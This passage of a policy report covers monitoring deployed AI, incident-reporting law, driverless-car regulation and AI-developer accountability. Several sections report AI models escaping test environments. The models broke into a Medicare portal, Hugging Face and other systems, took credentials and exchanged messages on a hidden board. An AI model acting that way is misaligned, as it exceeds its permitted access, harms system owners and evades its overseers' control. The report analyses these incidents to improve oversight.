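The alternative to better alerts is to give drivers more to do. The NTSB cites research in which cars that shared the steering with the driver kept less precisely to the middle of the lane but kept drivers more engaged. Shared steering requires hands on the wheel, so BlueCruise subscribers would lose the hands-free driving they pay for. It still seems better than relying on alerts alone, because an alert comes only after the driver has stopped paying attention.

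Smaller workloads should help reviewers check properly, although the evidence is indirect. In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when each correction took extra effort. Studies disagree about the effect of time pressure, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) suggests that it may depend on the task. Reviewers would need 333 hours to spend two minutes on each of the 10,000 cases in the example. If they reviewed only the 1,000 uncertain cases, they could spend 20 minutes on each in the same time, which is long enough to look up a patient's history or telephone a claimant. Managers would also have to stop judging reviewers by how many cases they clear, since the quickest way to clear a case is to agree with the system.

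## Monitoring after release and reporting incidents

Even a careful reviewer sees one case at a time, and so may not notice that a system is making twice as many mistakes as it did last year. In-service monitoring, the continuing measurement of how a system performs after release, can reveal such a change, as well as errors too rare to turn up in any affordable test. If monitoring reveals harm, the developer or deployer may have a legal duty to report it.

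### What to measure

A hospital that uses a sepsis tool could monitor five things.

| Measure | Example | When the figures arrive | How they can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of patients with a missing blood result | Within a day | The change may not affect accuracy |
| Outputs | Share of patients the tool flags | Within a day | Patients may really be sicker |
| Outcomes | Patients with sepsis whom the tool missed | Weeks later, after staff review the records | Prompt treatment changes the outcome |
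| Overrides | Share of alerts that staff dismiss | Within days | Staff may dismiss fewer alerts because they have stopped checking them |
| Complaints | Reports from staff, patients and relatives | Irregularly | People can't complain about an error they don't know about |

Outcomes are the most important measure, but they take the longest to observe, so the hospital needs the faster measures as early warnings. If the laboratory starts sending a result in different units, the average input will jump overnight, and engineers may find the fault before the tool misses a patient. However, monitoring inputs can miss some problems, because the link between the blood result and the disease can change while the results still look normal.

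The same measures take different forms in other sectors. A taxi company can track the share of stopped school buses that its cars pass illegally, and a benefits agency can track the share of its decisions that tribunals overturn. Australian officials had this information about Robodebt decisions for years and did not act on it.

### Who holds the data and who can switch the system off

A developer can pool data from all its customers but usually can't see what happened to the patients, while a hospital knows the outcomes but has few cases. They therefore need to share some data, and both should record which version of the software produced each output. A regulator or other outsider also needs access, because the developer has an interest in interpreting ambiguous figures in its own favour.

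Monitoring is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on the results. Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, a nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, told a conference in November 2026 that hospitals should decide who has that authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) lists three separate decisions: overriding the system immediately, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back into use.

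The clinician with the patient should be able to override the tool. There should always be someone on duty who can suspend it without permission from the supplier or the manager who bought it. Restoring it deserves more caution, since by then there is time to ask for evidence that the fault is gone. Drills can test whether staff know who makes each decision overnight.

### How long a doubled error rate can go unnoticed

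Take the hospital from earlier that has about 20 cases of sepsis a month and a tool that catches 80% of them. The tool normally misses four. If misses occur independently at an average of λ a month, the chance of exactly k misses in a month is

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

The hospital has to choose how many misses will trigger an investigation. With λ at 4, the probability of nine or more misses is about 2%, so an alarm set at nine would go off by chance about once every four years.

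Suppose the tool gets worse and catches only 60% of cases, so λ rises to 8. The chance of nine or more misses in a month is only 41%. On average the alarm would take about two and a half months to go off, by which time the tool would have missed about ten more patients than usual. The chance that the alarm would not go off in the first three months is 21%.

An alarm set at seven misses a month would catch the doubling in 69% of months, but it would also go off falsely in 11% of months, or more than once a year. Counting misses over three months works better. An alarm set at 20 misses a quarter has a 2% chance of going off when nothing is wrong and an 82% chance when the rate has doubled. But the hospital then has to wait for the end of the quarter.

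More data help a great deal. The table compares one hospital with ten similar hospitals that pool their counts.

| | One hospital | Ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Normal misses a month | 4 | 40 |
| Alarm set at | 9 | 54 |
| Months with a false alarm | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of catching a 50% rise in any one month | 15% | 80% |
| Chance of catching a doubling in any one month | 41% | Over 99% |

Random variation in a count grows only with the square root of the count. If a single hospital averages four misses a month, a typical month differs from that average by about two. If a group of hospitals averages 40, a typical month differs by only about six.

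A taxi fleet that drives ten times as far gets the same benefit, provided the company adjusts the alarm threshold as the fleet grows. If a company with four events a month doubles its mileage, it should expect eight. An alarm still set at nine events would then go off in 41% of months, even though the cars were driving as well as before. The company should monitor events per mile, or preferably per encounter with the situation that causes them.

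Pooling can also hide a local fault. If the tool gets worse at just one of the ten hospitals, the group's total rises from 40 to 44, and the pooled alarm goes off in only about 8% of months. That hospital's own alarm still has a 41% chance of going off each month. The group therefore needs both pooled and local alarms, although with ten local alarms, at least one will go off falsely in about one month in five.

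These figures assume that misses are independent. A flu outbreak could cause several misses at once and set off the alarm even if the tool has not changed, so an alarm should prompt an investigation rather than be treated as proof that the tool has changed.

### What companies have to report

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | What the authority publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
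| US crash-reporting order, as amended in 2025 | Makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance | Certain crashes with the automation in use at the time or up to 30 seconds before | Five days for serious crashes; monthly for minor driverless ones | Data on each crash, without confidential details |
| FDA adverse-event rules | Device manufacturers and hospitals | Death or serious injury; for manufacturers, also a malfunction that could cause either if it recurred | Usually 30 days for manufacturers and ten working days for hospitals | Individual reports, with some details removed |
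| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Developers | A "serious incident" | Usually 15 days; ten for a death, two for disrupted critical infrastructure | No duty to publish individual reports |
| EU AI Act: the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish individual reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
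| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | Nothing yet: both take effect in 2027 |

The 2025 change to the crash-reporting order removed the duty to report driver-assistance crashes in which nobody was hurt or killed, according to School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026). The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, defended it as an efficiency measure that would help American companies compete. Critics replied that it would make trends in malfunctions harder to spot. The critics have the better argument, because minor crashes give an earlier warning than deaths do. But even the older version of the order required reports only after a crash, so none of the 19 school-bus incidents in Austin would have triggered one.

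The FDA's rule on malfunctions is the only one in the table that clearly covers near misses. But it works only if somebody recognises the malfunction, which is unlikely when a tool misses a case of sepsis. The rule also doesn't cover products that are not medical devices, such as most AI scribes.

The AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). The Commission gave August 2026 as the starting date for high-risk systems, but later in 2025 it proposed delaying the rules for these systems. Both duties rely on the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes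 that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The Commission has tried to make reporting less daunting. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, points out that a company that reports a serious incident is not admitting wrongdoing.

In July 2025 China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The US state laws set firm deadlines, such as 72 hours, but cover a narrow set of incidents, mainly those involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no case of an AI agent breaking out of a test has clearly met that threshold, and that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such cases.

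### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI model that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
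|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials find out | 92 |

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The company had found the incident by searching the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If it had deleted those records after a month, the Australian government might never have heard about the break-in.

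None of the duties in the table clearly required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. If a 72-hour rule had applied from 12 August, the agency would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. California's 15-day deadline would have brought the notice forward by two weeks. Both deadlines run from when the company discovers the incident, so only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before that.

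Under the American state laws, a developer reports incidents to the state, but an official in California might not have known whom to contact in Canberra. A useful rule would require the developer to notify the owner of the affected system directly, through a contact point that is staffed around the clock.

OpenAI's models had also accessed three other Australian government websites without permission. Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reports that the company told the Victorian health department on 10 September, a crime statistics bureau on 18 September and a national health institute on 24 September. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the access and for the company's handling of the response. According to Fischer and Presta, the company admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings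 instead of waiting to complete its investigation.

Companies have a reason to delay reporting, since early findings can be wrong. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but Stanciuc later wrote that the model took login credentials. Still, an agency that hears early can fix the vulnerability and search its logs, even if some details change. A short notice within days, followed by a full report, would warn agencies early and give companies time to check their findings. OpenAI has promised a taskforce of local experts who will propose better reporting rules by the end of 2026, and the Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

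### Hugging Face and the EU inquiry

OpenAI disclosed another incident much faster. In July 2026, models it was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff linked the alert to the intrusion the next day. On 21 July they told Hugging Face and the public, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

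OpenAI's first announcement (2026) described its findings as preliminary. A week later the company added that the models had also used accounts on four other services. It published a technical report on 26 August, the same day that the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent assessment. This sequence is roughly the two-stage reporting that was missing in Australia. One likely reason for the difference is that Hugging Face had already disclosed the incident publicly, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet for long.

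OpenAI's monitoring was weaker than its disclosure. In late May, an internal team had seen models exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. After a related outage on 4 July, OpenAI's security team fixed the faults it knew about and tests resumed. About a week later, the models were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the response to the outage did not know about the models' message board. Whoever decides to restart a system needs to know everything that staff have already noticed.

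OpenAI also told the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose AI. Commentators disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act's definition of a serious incident covers it, since nobody was hurt and no critical infrastructure failed. Commission guidance says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. The Act also exempts research, and the break-in happened during a test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies.

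In October the AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems during tests. Euronews first reported the questions in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In early December a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, although some later accounts describe this as an investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

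The unclear threshold leaves companies a lot of discretion over what they report and when. OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate security incident known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

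The rules would be clearer if they named unauthorised access to someone else's system as a trigger for reporting, whether or not anyone can show serious harm. This seems unlikely to overwhelm regulators with trivial reports if the rule covers only real break-ins, because Anthropic found just four incidents of that severity in about 481 million records.

### Why news reports can't give a failure rate

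A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses. Databases built from news stories record only some of the failures and usually omit the number of uses.

In an invented example, one medical chatbot gives dangerous advice 100 times in ten million uses, and journalists report ten of the cases. A second gives dangerous advice 50 times in 100,000 uses, and journalists report one. A database of these reports would show ten incidents for the first chatbot and one for the second, although the second is 50 times as dangerous per use. Journalists' attention also changes over time, so the number of entries can rise while the products get safer.

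Even the number of events is uncertain. The OECD's monitor has two entries that appear to describe the same break-in at Hugging Face: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), dated 28 July. The AI Incident Database groups the company statements and later news stories under one entry.

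These collections are also weak evidence about remedies. Popchanovska and colleagues studied the responses reported in 9,705 entries from three databases, with one media article per entry. They caution that a reported response may be only an announcement, and that they did not check whether anyone carried it out or if it worked.

Compulsory reports are more complete than voluntary ones, but comparing systems also requires knowing how much each one is used. Tesla accounted for more than 800 of 1,040 crashes reported to the US government in one year, according to School Bus Fleet. Tesla has a very large number of cars with driver assistance, and these cars can send it crash data automatically, while some other makers may never learn of a crash. The total therefore doesn't show whether Tesla's system is more dangerous per mile than its competitors'.

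News databases are much better at revealing unforeseen kinds of failure than at measuring how often they occur. A single video from Atlanta prompted the federal investigation into how Waymo's vehicles behave around school buses. Engineers can add such a case to their list of hazards without knowing how common it is.

### ECRI's project with the FDA

American hospitals may get better figures from a project that ECRI announced in November 2026. The FDA has given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use, and ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part. According to Health Data Management, ECRI gave no timetable, budget or names of hospitals, so the project is still mostly a plan.

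ECRI has separately extended its network for reporting problems with medical devices to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports. The two efforts could complement each other, because staff reports can reveal unexpected problems quickly and measurements across hospitals can show how often a device fails.

For ECRI to calculate how often each tool makes mistakes, hospitals would have to send it the number of patients the tool assessed as well as the number it got wrong. They would also need to agree on what counts as a missed case and record the software version. Staff must be willing to report their own mistakes, too. American aviation has encouraged such reports since the 1970s by having NASA, which can't punish pilots, collect them confidentially for the regulator.

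The potential gain is large. If 50 hospitals like the one in the example took part, their tools would together normally miss about 200 patients a month. An alarm set at 230 missed patients would have a false-alarm rate of about 2% and would detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 75% in about 90% of months. At a single hospital, the same fall would mean one extra missed patient a month.

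## Checking whether recommendations have been adopted

ECRI's project has a contract and has been announced, but no hospitals have been named so far. A newspaper could still report that the FDA has "adopted" real-world monitoring of medical AI, and would probably use the same word for a system that had been catching faulty tools for years. Anyone judging whether a problem has been dealt with needs to know whether "adopted" refers to an announced project or a working system.

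### Five meanings of "adopted"

Someone can recommend a measure, the organisation concerned can promise it, and a law can require it. The organisation can then carry it out, and the measure may or may not work. The table applies these distinctions to a hospital's silent trial of a tool, in which staff don't see its alerts.

| Stage | Evidence that establishes it | Example for a silent trial | What is still unknown |
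|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | A published document naming the measure and who should take it | A professional society's guideline | Whether anyone agreed |
| Promised | A dated statement by the organisation that would do the work | A hospital's announcement that it will test every new tool | Whether the tests happen |
| Legally required | A law that is in force and covers this organisation | A licensing rule that makes the trial compulsory | Whether hospitals comply |
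| Carried out | Records that an outsider has inspected | Logs of the hidden alerts and the patients' outcomes | Whether patients are safer |
| Shown to work | A comparison of harm with and without the measure | Fewer missed cases at hospitals that ran trials | Whether it would work elsewhere |

Measures don't always pass through the stages in this order. Many hospitals test tools even though no law requires it. New York police promised that supervisors would review facial recognition searches, but often skipped the review.

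The usual mistake is to treat evidence of one stage of adoption as evidence of a later one. Waymo's recall update reached every affected car, which shows that the company carried out the recall but not that the update worked. The federal query of November 2026 is about whether it did.

### The UN rules on driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, governments at a UN forum in Geneva approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* says that a car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout the product's life. They must show that their tests, including any simulations, are credible and that the car poses no unreasonable risk. After release, they must monitor and report on its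 performance, and each car must record safety data.

The rules do not quantify any of this. Sidley's legal analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity" and quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

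That choice suits learned software, but it means that an official has to judge an argument, and the Nimrod case showed that such judgements can go badly wrong. Britain has already identified requirements in the regulation that have no matching provisions for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of one of its papers from autumn 2026. A manufacturer could be legally bound by such a requirement while officials had no agreed way to check compliance.

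Other gaps concern faults that have already occurred. Another British paper suggests looking further at remote assistance and raises the question of what a car should do when expected remote support does not arrive. The Austin car that passed a school bus received an answer from its remote worker, but it was wrong. Japan has asked how the rules should treat cars in which a single AI model does everything from seeing to steering, since investigators may struggle to find the cause when one crashes.

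The European Commission has made some progress on monitoring by testing two candidate warning signs on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better one, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883, which means it would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The records come from human drivers, so someone still has to check whether the same sign works for automated ones.

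The treaty a country has joined determines whether the global rules for self-driving cars bind it. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* explains that governments passed identical rules in two votes, one for each of two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, a car design approved by one member can be sold in the others. The United States, Canada and China are outside that agreement and voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for members to recognise each other's approvals.

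Even for members of the 1958 agreement, the rules are not yet law. The official notice, dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026), although UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote. The regulation fails if more than one-fifth object, which means at least 13 of the 62. That is unlikely because every member that voted was in favour, so the regulation should enter into force at the end of January 2027. A country can still opt out of applying it. Approval covers only the vehicle, and whether it may drive on a particular road without a person depends on national or local traffic law.

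FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes the rules as the start of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation of this technology". This reading is right, because the vote shows a good deal about what governments now expect of a developer but is not evidence that a given car meets those expectations.

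### American and European law

The US vote in Geneva did not change US law. Under the 1998 agreement, each country decides through its own procedures whether to use the text, and Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not copy it into its regulations. A requirement of "no unreasonable risk" does not fit well with the federal system, in which vehicle standards must be specific and objective and manufacturers certify their own vehicles against them.

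When Sidley published its analysis in early 2026, no federal regulation covered automated driving as a whole. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated cars and replace many state rules. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, will take comments until at least 31 July 2027. The proposed topics include work zones, remote assistance and interactions with emergency responders, all of which have been involved in Waymo's faults. Federal law does not require a safety case before a driverless car goes into service, although American companies must file recalls and report certain crashes, and states such as California can suspend permits.

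China seems to be moving faster. It told the UN working party that it had based a national regulation on the draft and added more detailed provisions, according to UNECE.

In Europe, the main duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amending law postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
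|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products that other EU safety laws regulate | 2 August 2028 |

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay to the fact that the technical standards and guidelines companies were supposed to work from were not ready. The same law also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

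If a benefits agency in the EU describes its fraud model as "compliant with the AI Act" in December 2026, it may mean only that the Act's main duties don't apply yet. Cars are largely exempt from these duties because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval.

### What happened to the crash investigators' recommendations

The NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations, but it tracks the replies and gives each recommendation a public status. "Open—Acceptable Response" means that the recipient has a satisfactory plan, and "Closed—Acceptable Action" means that it has done what the board asked. The US Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, must reply within 90 days, but companies do not have to reply.

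The board has been making recommendations about driving automation since its report on the 2016 Tesla crash in Florida.

| Issued | Recommendation | Sent to | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Restrict driving automation to the conditions it was designed for, and detect inattentive drivers better | Six carmakers | Five had replied by early 2020; Tesla still had not formally replied in October 2021 |
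| 2017 | Check that carmakers have built in such restrictions | NHTSA | The board's 2020 report gave it the status "Open—Unacceptable Response" |
| 2017 | Make carmakers report crashes, and also miles driven with the automation on | NHTSA | A 2021 order requires reports of certain crashes but not of miles |
| 2019 | Make companies submit a safety assessment before testing automated cars on public roads | NHTSA | Federal assessments remained voluntary |
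| 2026 | Improve driver monitoring after the BlueCruise crashes | Ford and NHTSA | Ford promised "serious consideration" |

A measure can lose much of its value when it is only partly adopted, as with the recommendation on crashes and miles. The order gives NHTSA the number of crashes but not the miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate. Tesla's crash total has the same problem.

Tesla took six years to carry out part of the board's 2017 recommendation. In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, it recalled about two million cars in the United States to add warnings and checks to Autopilot. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a query into whether that remedy was adequate, partly because cars with the update had crashed.

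A closed recommendation is good evidence that the recipient acted, but weaker evidence of a safety benefit, because the board generally assesses what the recipient did and seldom has the data to measure how many crashes that prevented. Recommendations also cannot exist until an investigation ends. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the Austin school-bus case and the Santa Monica collision as open in April 2026.

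### What AI developers disclose

Outsiders who audit AI developers mostly have to work from what the companies publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent AI agents up to the end of 2025. It found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. An evaluation of the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent can take actions, such as deleting files, that a model that only writes text cannot.

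The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked independent experts to grade eight developers on their safety practices for its *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2025. The best grade was a C+. Both audits describe companies as they were about a year ago, and several of the companies have since disclosed much more about their incidents.

These audits can't distinguish a company that does no testing from one that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing about it. A low score is therefore firm evidence of poor disclosure but only suggests poor practice. A high score can also mislead, because a company can publish an impressive policy that its engineers ignore. To find out what a company actually does, an auditor needs to see test records and talk to staff.

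### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes its main terms: "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The controls are supposed to monitor what a model can do and how well its conduct matches its developer's aims, and to stop it from breaking into computer systems.

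Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a means of enforcing it. The task force that oversees the accord has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

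The original text had no dates, but the companies agreed to some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives these dates. The right-hand column below lists what could show that each company had kept its word.

| Deadline | Commitment | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's staff, budget and power to delay a release |
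| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A contract that grants access to records and a right to publish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards, and test results against them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | A published account of what the committee found |

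None of the deadlines had arrived when the White House published the list. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so all six companies could meet every deadline by February 2027 before any auditor reports a finding. The board committees might have only the companies' own reports at their first meetings. The promise worded "aim to hold" is also weaker than the other four.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies, including every signatory of the new accord except SpaceX, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored them on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model's parameters, 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of these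 probably had decent security but preferred not to describe it, which is an argument for letting an auditor inspect it.

The new accord is better designed than the old one because it includes auditors and dates. It is only a promise for now, but it could become binding, since its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". The ten Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others accepted in early December after talks that King Charles III had started, are also promises. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes them as commitments to a "human-centred approach", which would be harder to audit than a hiring deadline.

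### What hospitals and financial firms report

The best figures on deployers come from American hospitals. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 survey. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and most of those got them from the company that supplied their medical records software. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias.

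Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger group or had built the models themselves. Poorer, independent hospitals that buy finished products are therefore the least likely to find out that a product works badly on their own patients.

A federal analysis of the following year's survey gave higher figures, with 82% of users evaluating their tools for accuracy, 74% evaluating them for bias and 79% monitoring them after introduction. Some of the rise may be real, but different researchers did the two analyses and may have counted testing differently. For example, a hospital that had checked one of its ten models might count as a tester in one analysis but not the other.

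A little over half of the hospitals approached in 2023 replied. If 55% of the hospitals using models replied, and 61% of those tested them for accuracy, the true share that tested would be between 34% (if no non-respondents tested) and 79% (if all of them did). Neither extreme is plausible, but hospitals with too few staff to answer a survey may also have too few to test software.

The survey also relied on hospitals' own accounts, and nobody inspected their tests. A hospital that reported evaluating a system for accuracy could have run a two-month silent trial or spent an afternoon with a spreadsheet from the supplier. The survey is therefore better evidence than a promise, but it doesn't show that the tests were adequate.

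*Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by Britain's financial regulators, found that three-quarters already used AI and 84% had made someone accountable for their approach to it. Only 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they understood it partly. Firms often attributed their partial understanding to using models built by outside suppliers. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool is in the same position. The survey didn't measure local testing, but a firm that only partly understands a model will find it hard to design a good test for it.

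### Responses reported in the news

For other sectors, the broadest evidence comes from press reports. Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to list the actions reportedly taken in response to each of 9,705 entries in three incident databases. The model found at least one action for 6,902 entries. A formatting fault removed nine of these, leaving 6,893 for the model to classify.

The researchers started from an MIT list of 23 types of safety measure, drawn from published frameworks. They found that it had no proper place for much of what happens after an incident, so they added nine types. Two of these, investigating the incident and providing training or support, fit within existing categories. The rest form four new categories:

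| Response | Share of classified entries, by database |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation or limits on sales | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

Denial is almost certainly more common than the table shows, because news outlets report explicit refusals but seldom write about companies that say nothing. The table also exaggerates how much of the response is legal, since lawsuits and fines are public while engineers' repairs usually leave no public record.

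The researchers warn that they did not check whether these responses happened or helped. This matters because the model put different kinds of response in the same list. For example, it listed nine responses to disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, including an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels, and a statement that thousands of people "will be working around the clock" to flag content. A reader could check the removal, but the apology changes nothing about the app and the statement is a promise.

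The method can also place a response at a later stage than the evidence supports. When another AI model compared 375 extracted statements with the original articles, it found 86.7% of them faithful. Most of the others had dropped the article's hedging or attribution. Such errors are serious here because they can turn "the company says it has fixed the fault" into "the company fixed the fault".

The share of entries with no recorded response was 5% in the AI Incident Database, 18% in AIAAIC and 35% in the OECD's monitor. The OECD's collection includes hazards as well as incidents, and the model also gave the "no mitigation" label to articles that did not describe an AI incident, so the 35% figure does not show that companies ignore a third of the incidents in it.

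News reports occasionally show that a change was made. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. Anyone there could confirm this by trying to log in. OpenAI restored the service after correcting several of the violations, while the investigation continued.

### Why measures stall

Cost explains part of the gap, at least in hospitals, since those with more money test more. It doesn't explain why so many hospitals in the 2023 survey tested for accuracy but not for bias. Once a hospital has matched a tool's predictions to its patients' outcomes, splitting the results by sex or ethnicity takes little extra work. It is harder to find enough patients in each group and someone who knows how to interpret small numbers.

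Missing expertise is a good explanation for the hospital figures, because hospitals able to build a model were more likely to test one. It doesn't explain the developers' record well, since the companies behind the leading AI agents employ some of the best testers in the world and still published little about most of their products. Duball relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company ignored them. Executives had pressed for faster testing. OpenAI had the expertise but seems to have given priority to speed.

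The evidence for weak enforcement is stronger. Tesla did not formally reply to the NTSB's recommendations for more than four years, then updated two million cars after an investigation by an agency that can order recalls. Further crashes and bad publicity in between may also have influenced the company. The other five carmakers replied without being compelled to, so enforcement probably matters most for the least willing companies, where safety rules are also most needed. Enforcement has limits, though, as the regulator later had to ask whether Tesla's update was good enough.

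Courts may fill some of the gap. Although lawsuits come after the harm, they can force a company to hand over records that it would not disclose under any voluntary accord. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

Unclear responsibility is a real problem, but its importance is easy to overstate. Most British financial firms have named someone accountable for AI, yet most still don't fully understand the AI they use. A named person helps only if they can get information from the supplier and refuse to switch the system on. Shared responsibility causes more trouble. For example, medical groups and manufacturers disagree over who should report on AI devices in use.

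Some organisations hold back from adopting a measure because they doubt that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, as British police forces did when they objected to the higher threshold for face matches. Such doubt is a better reason to test the measure than to abandon it.

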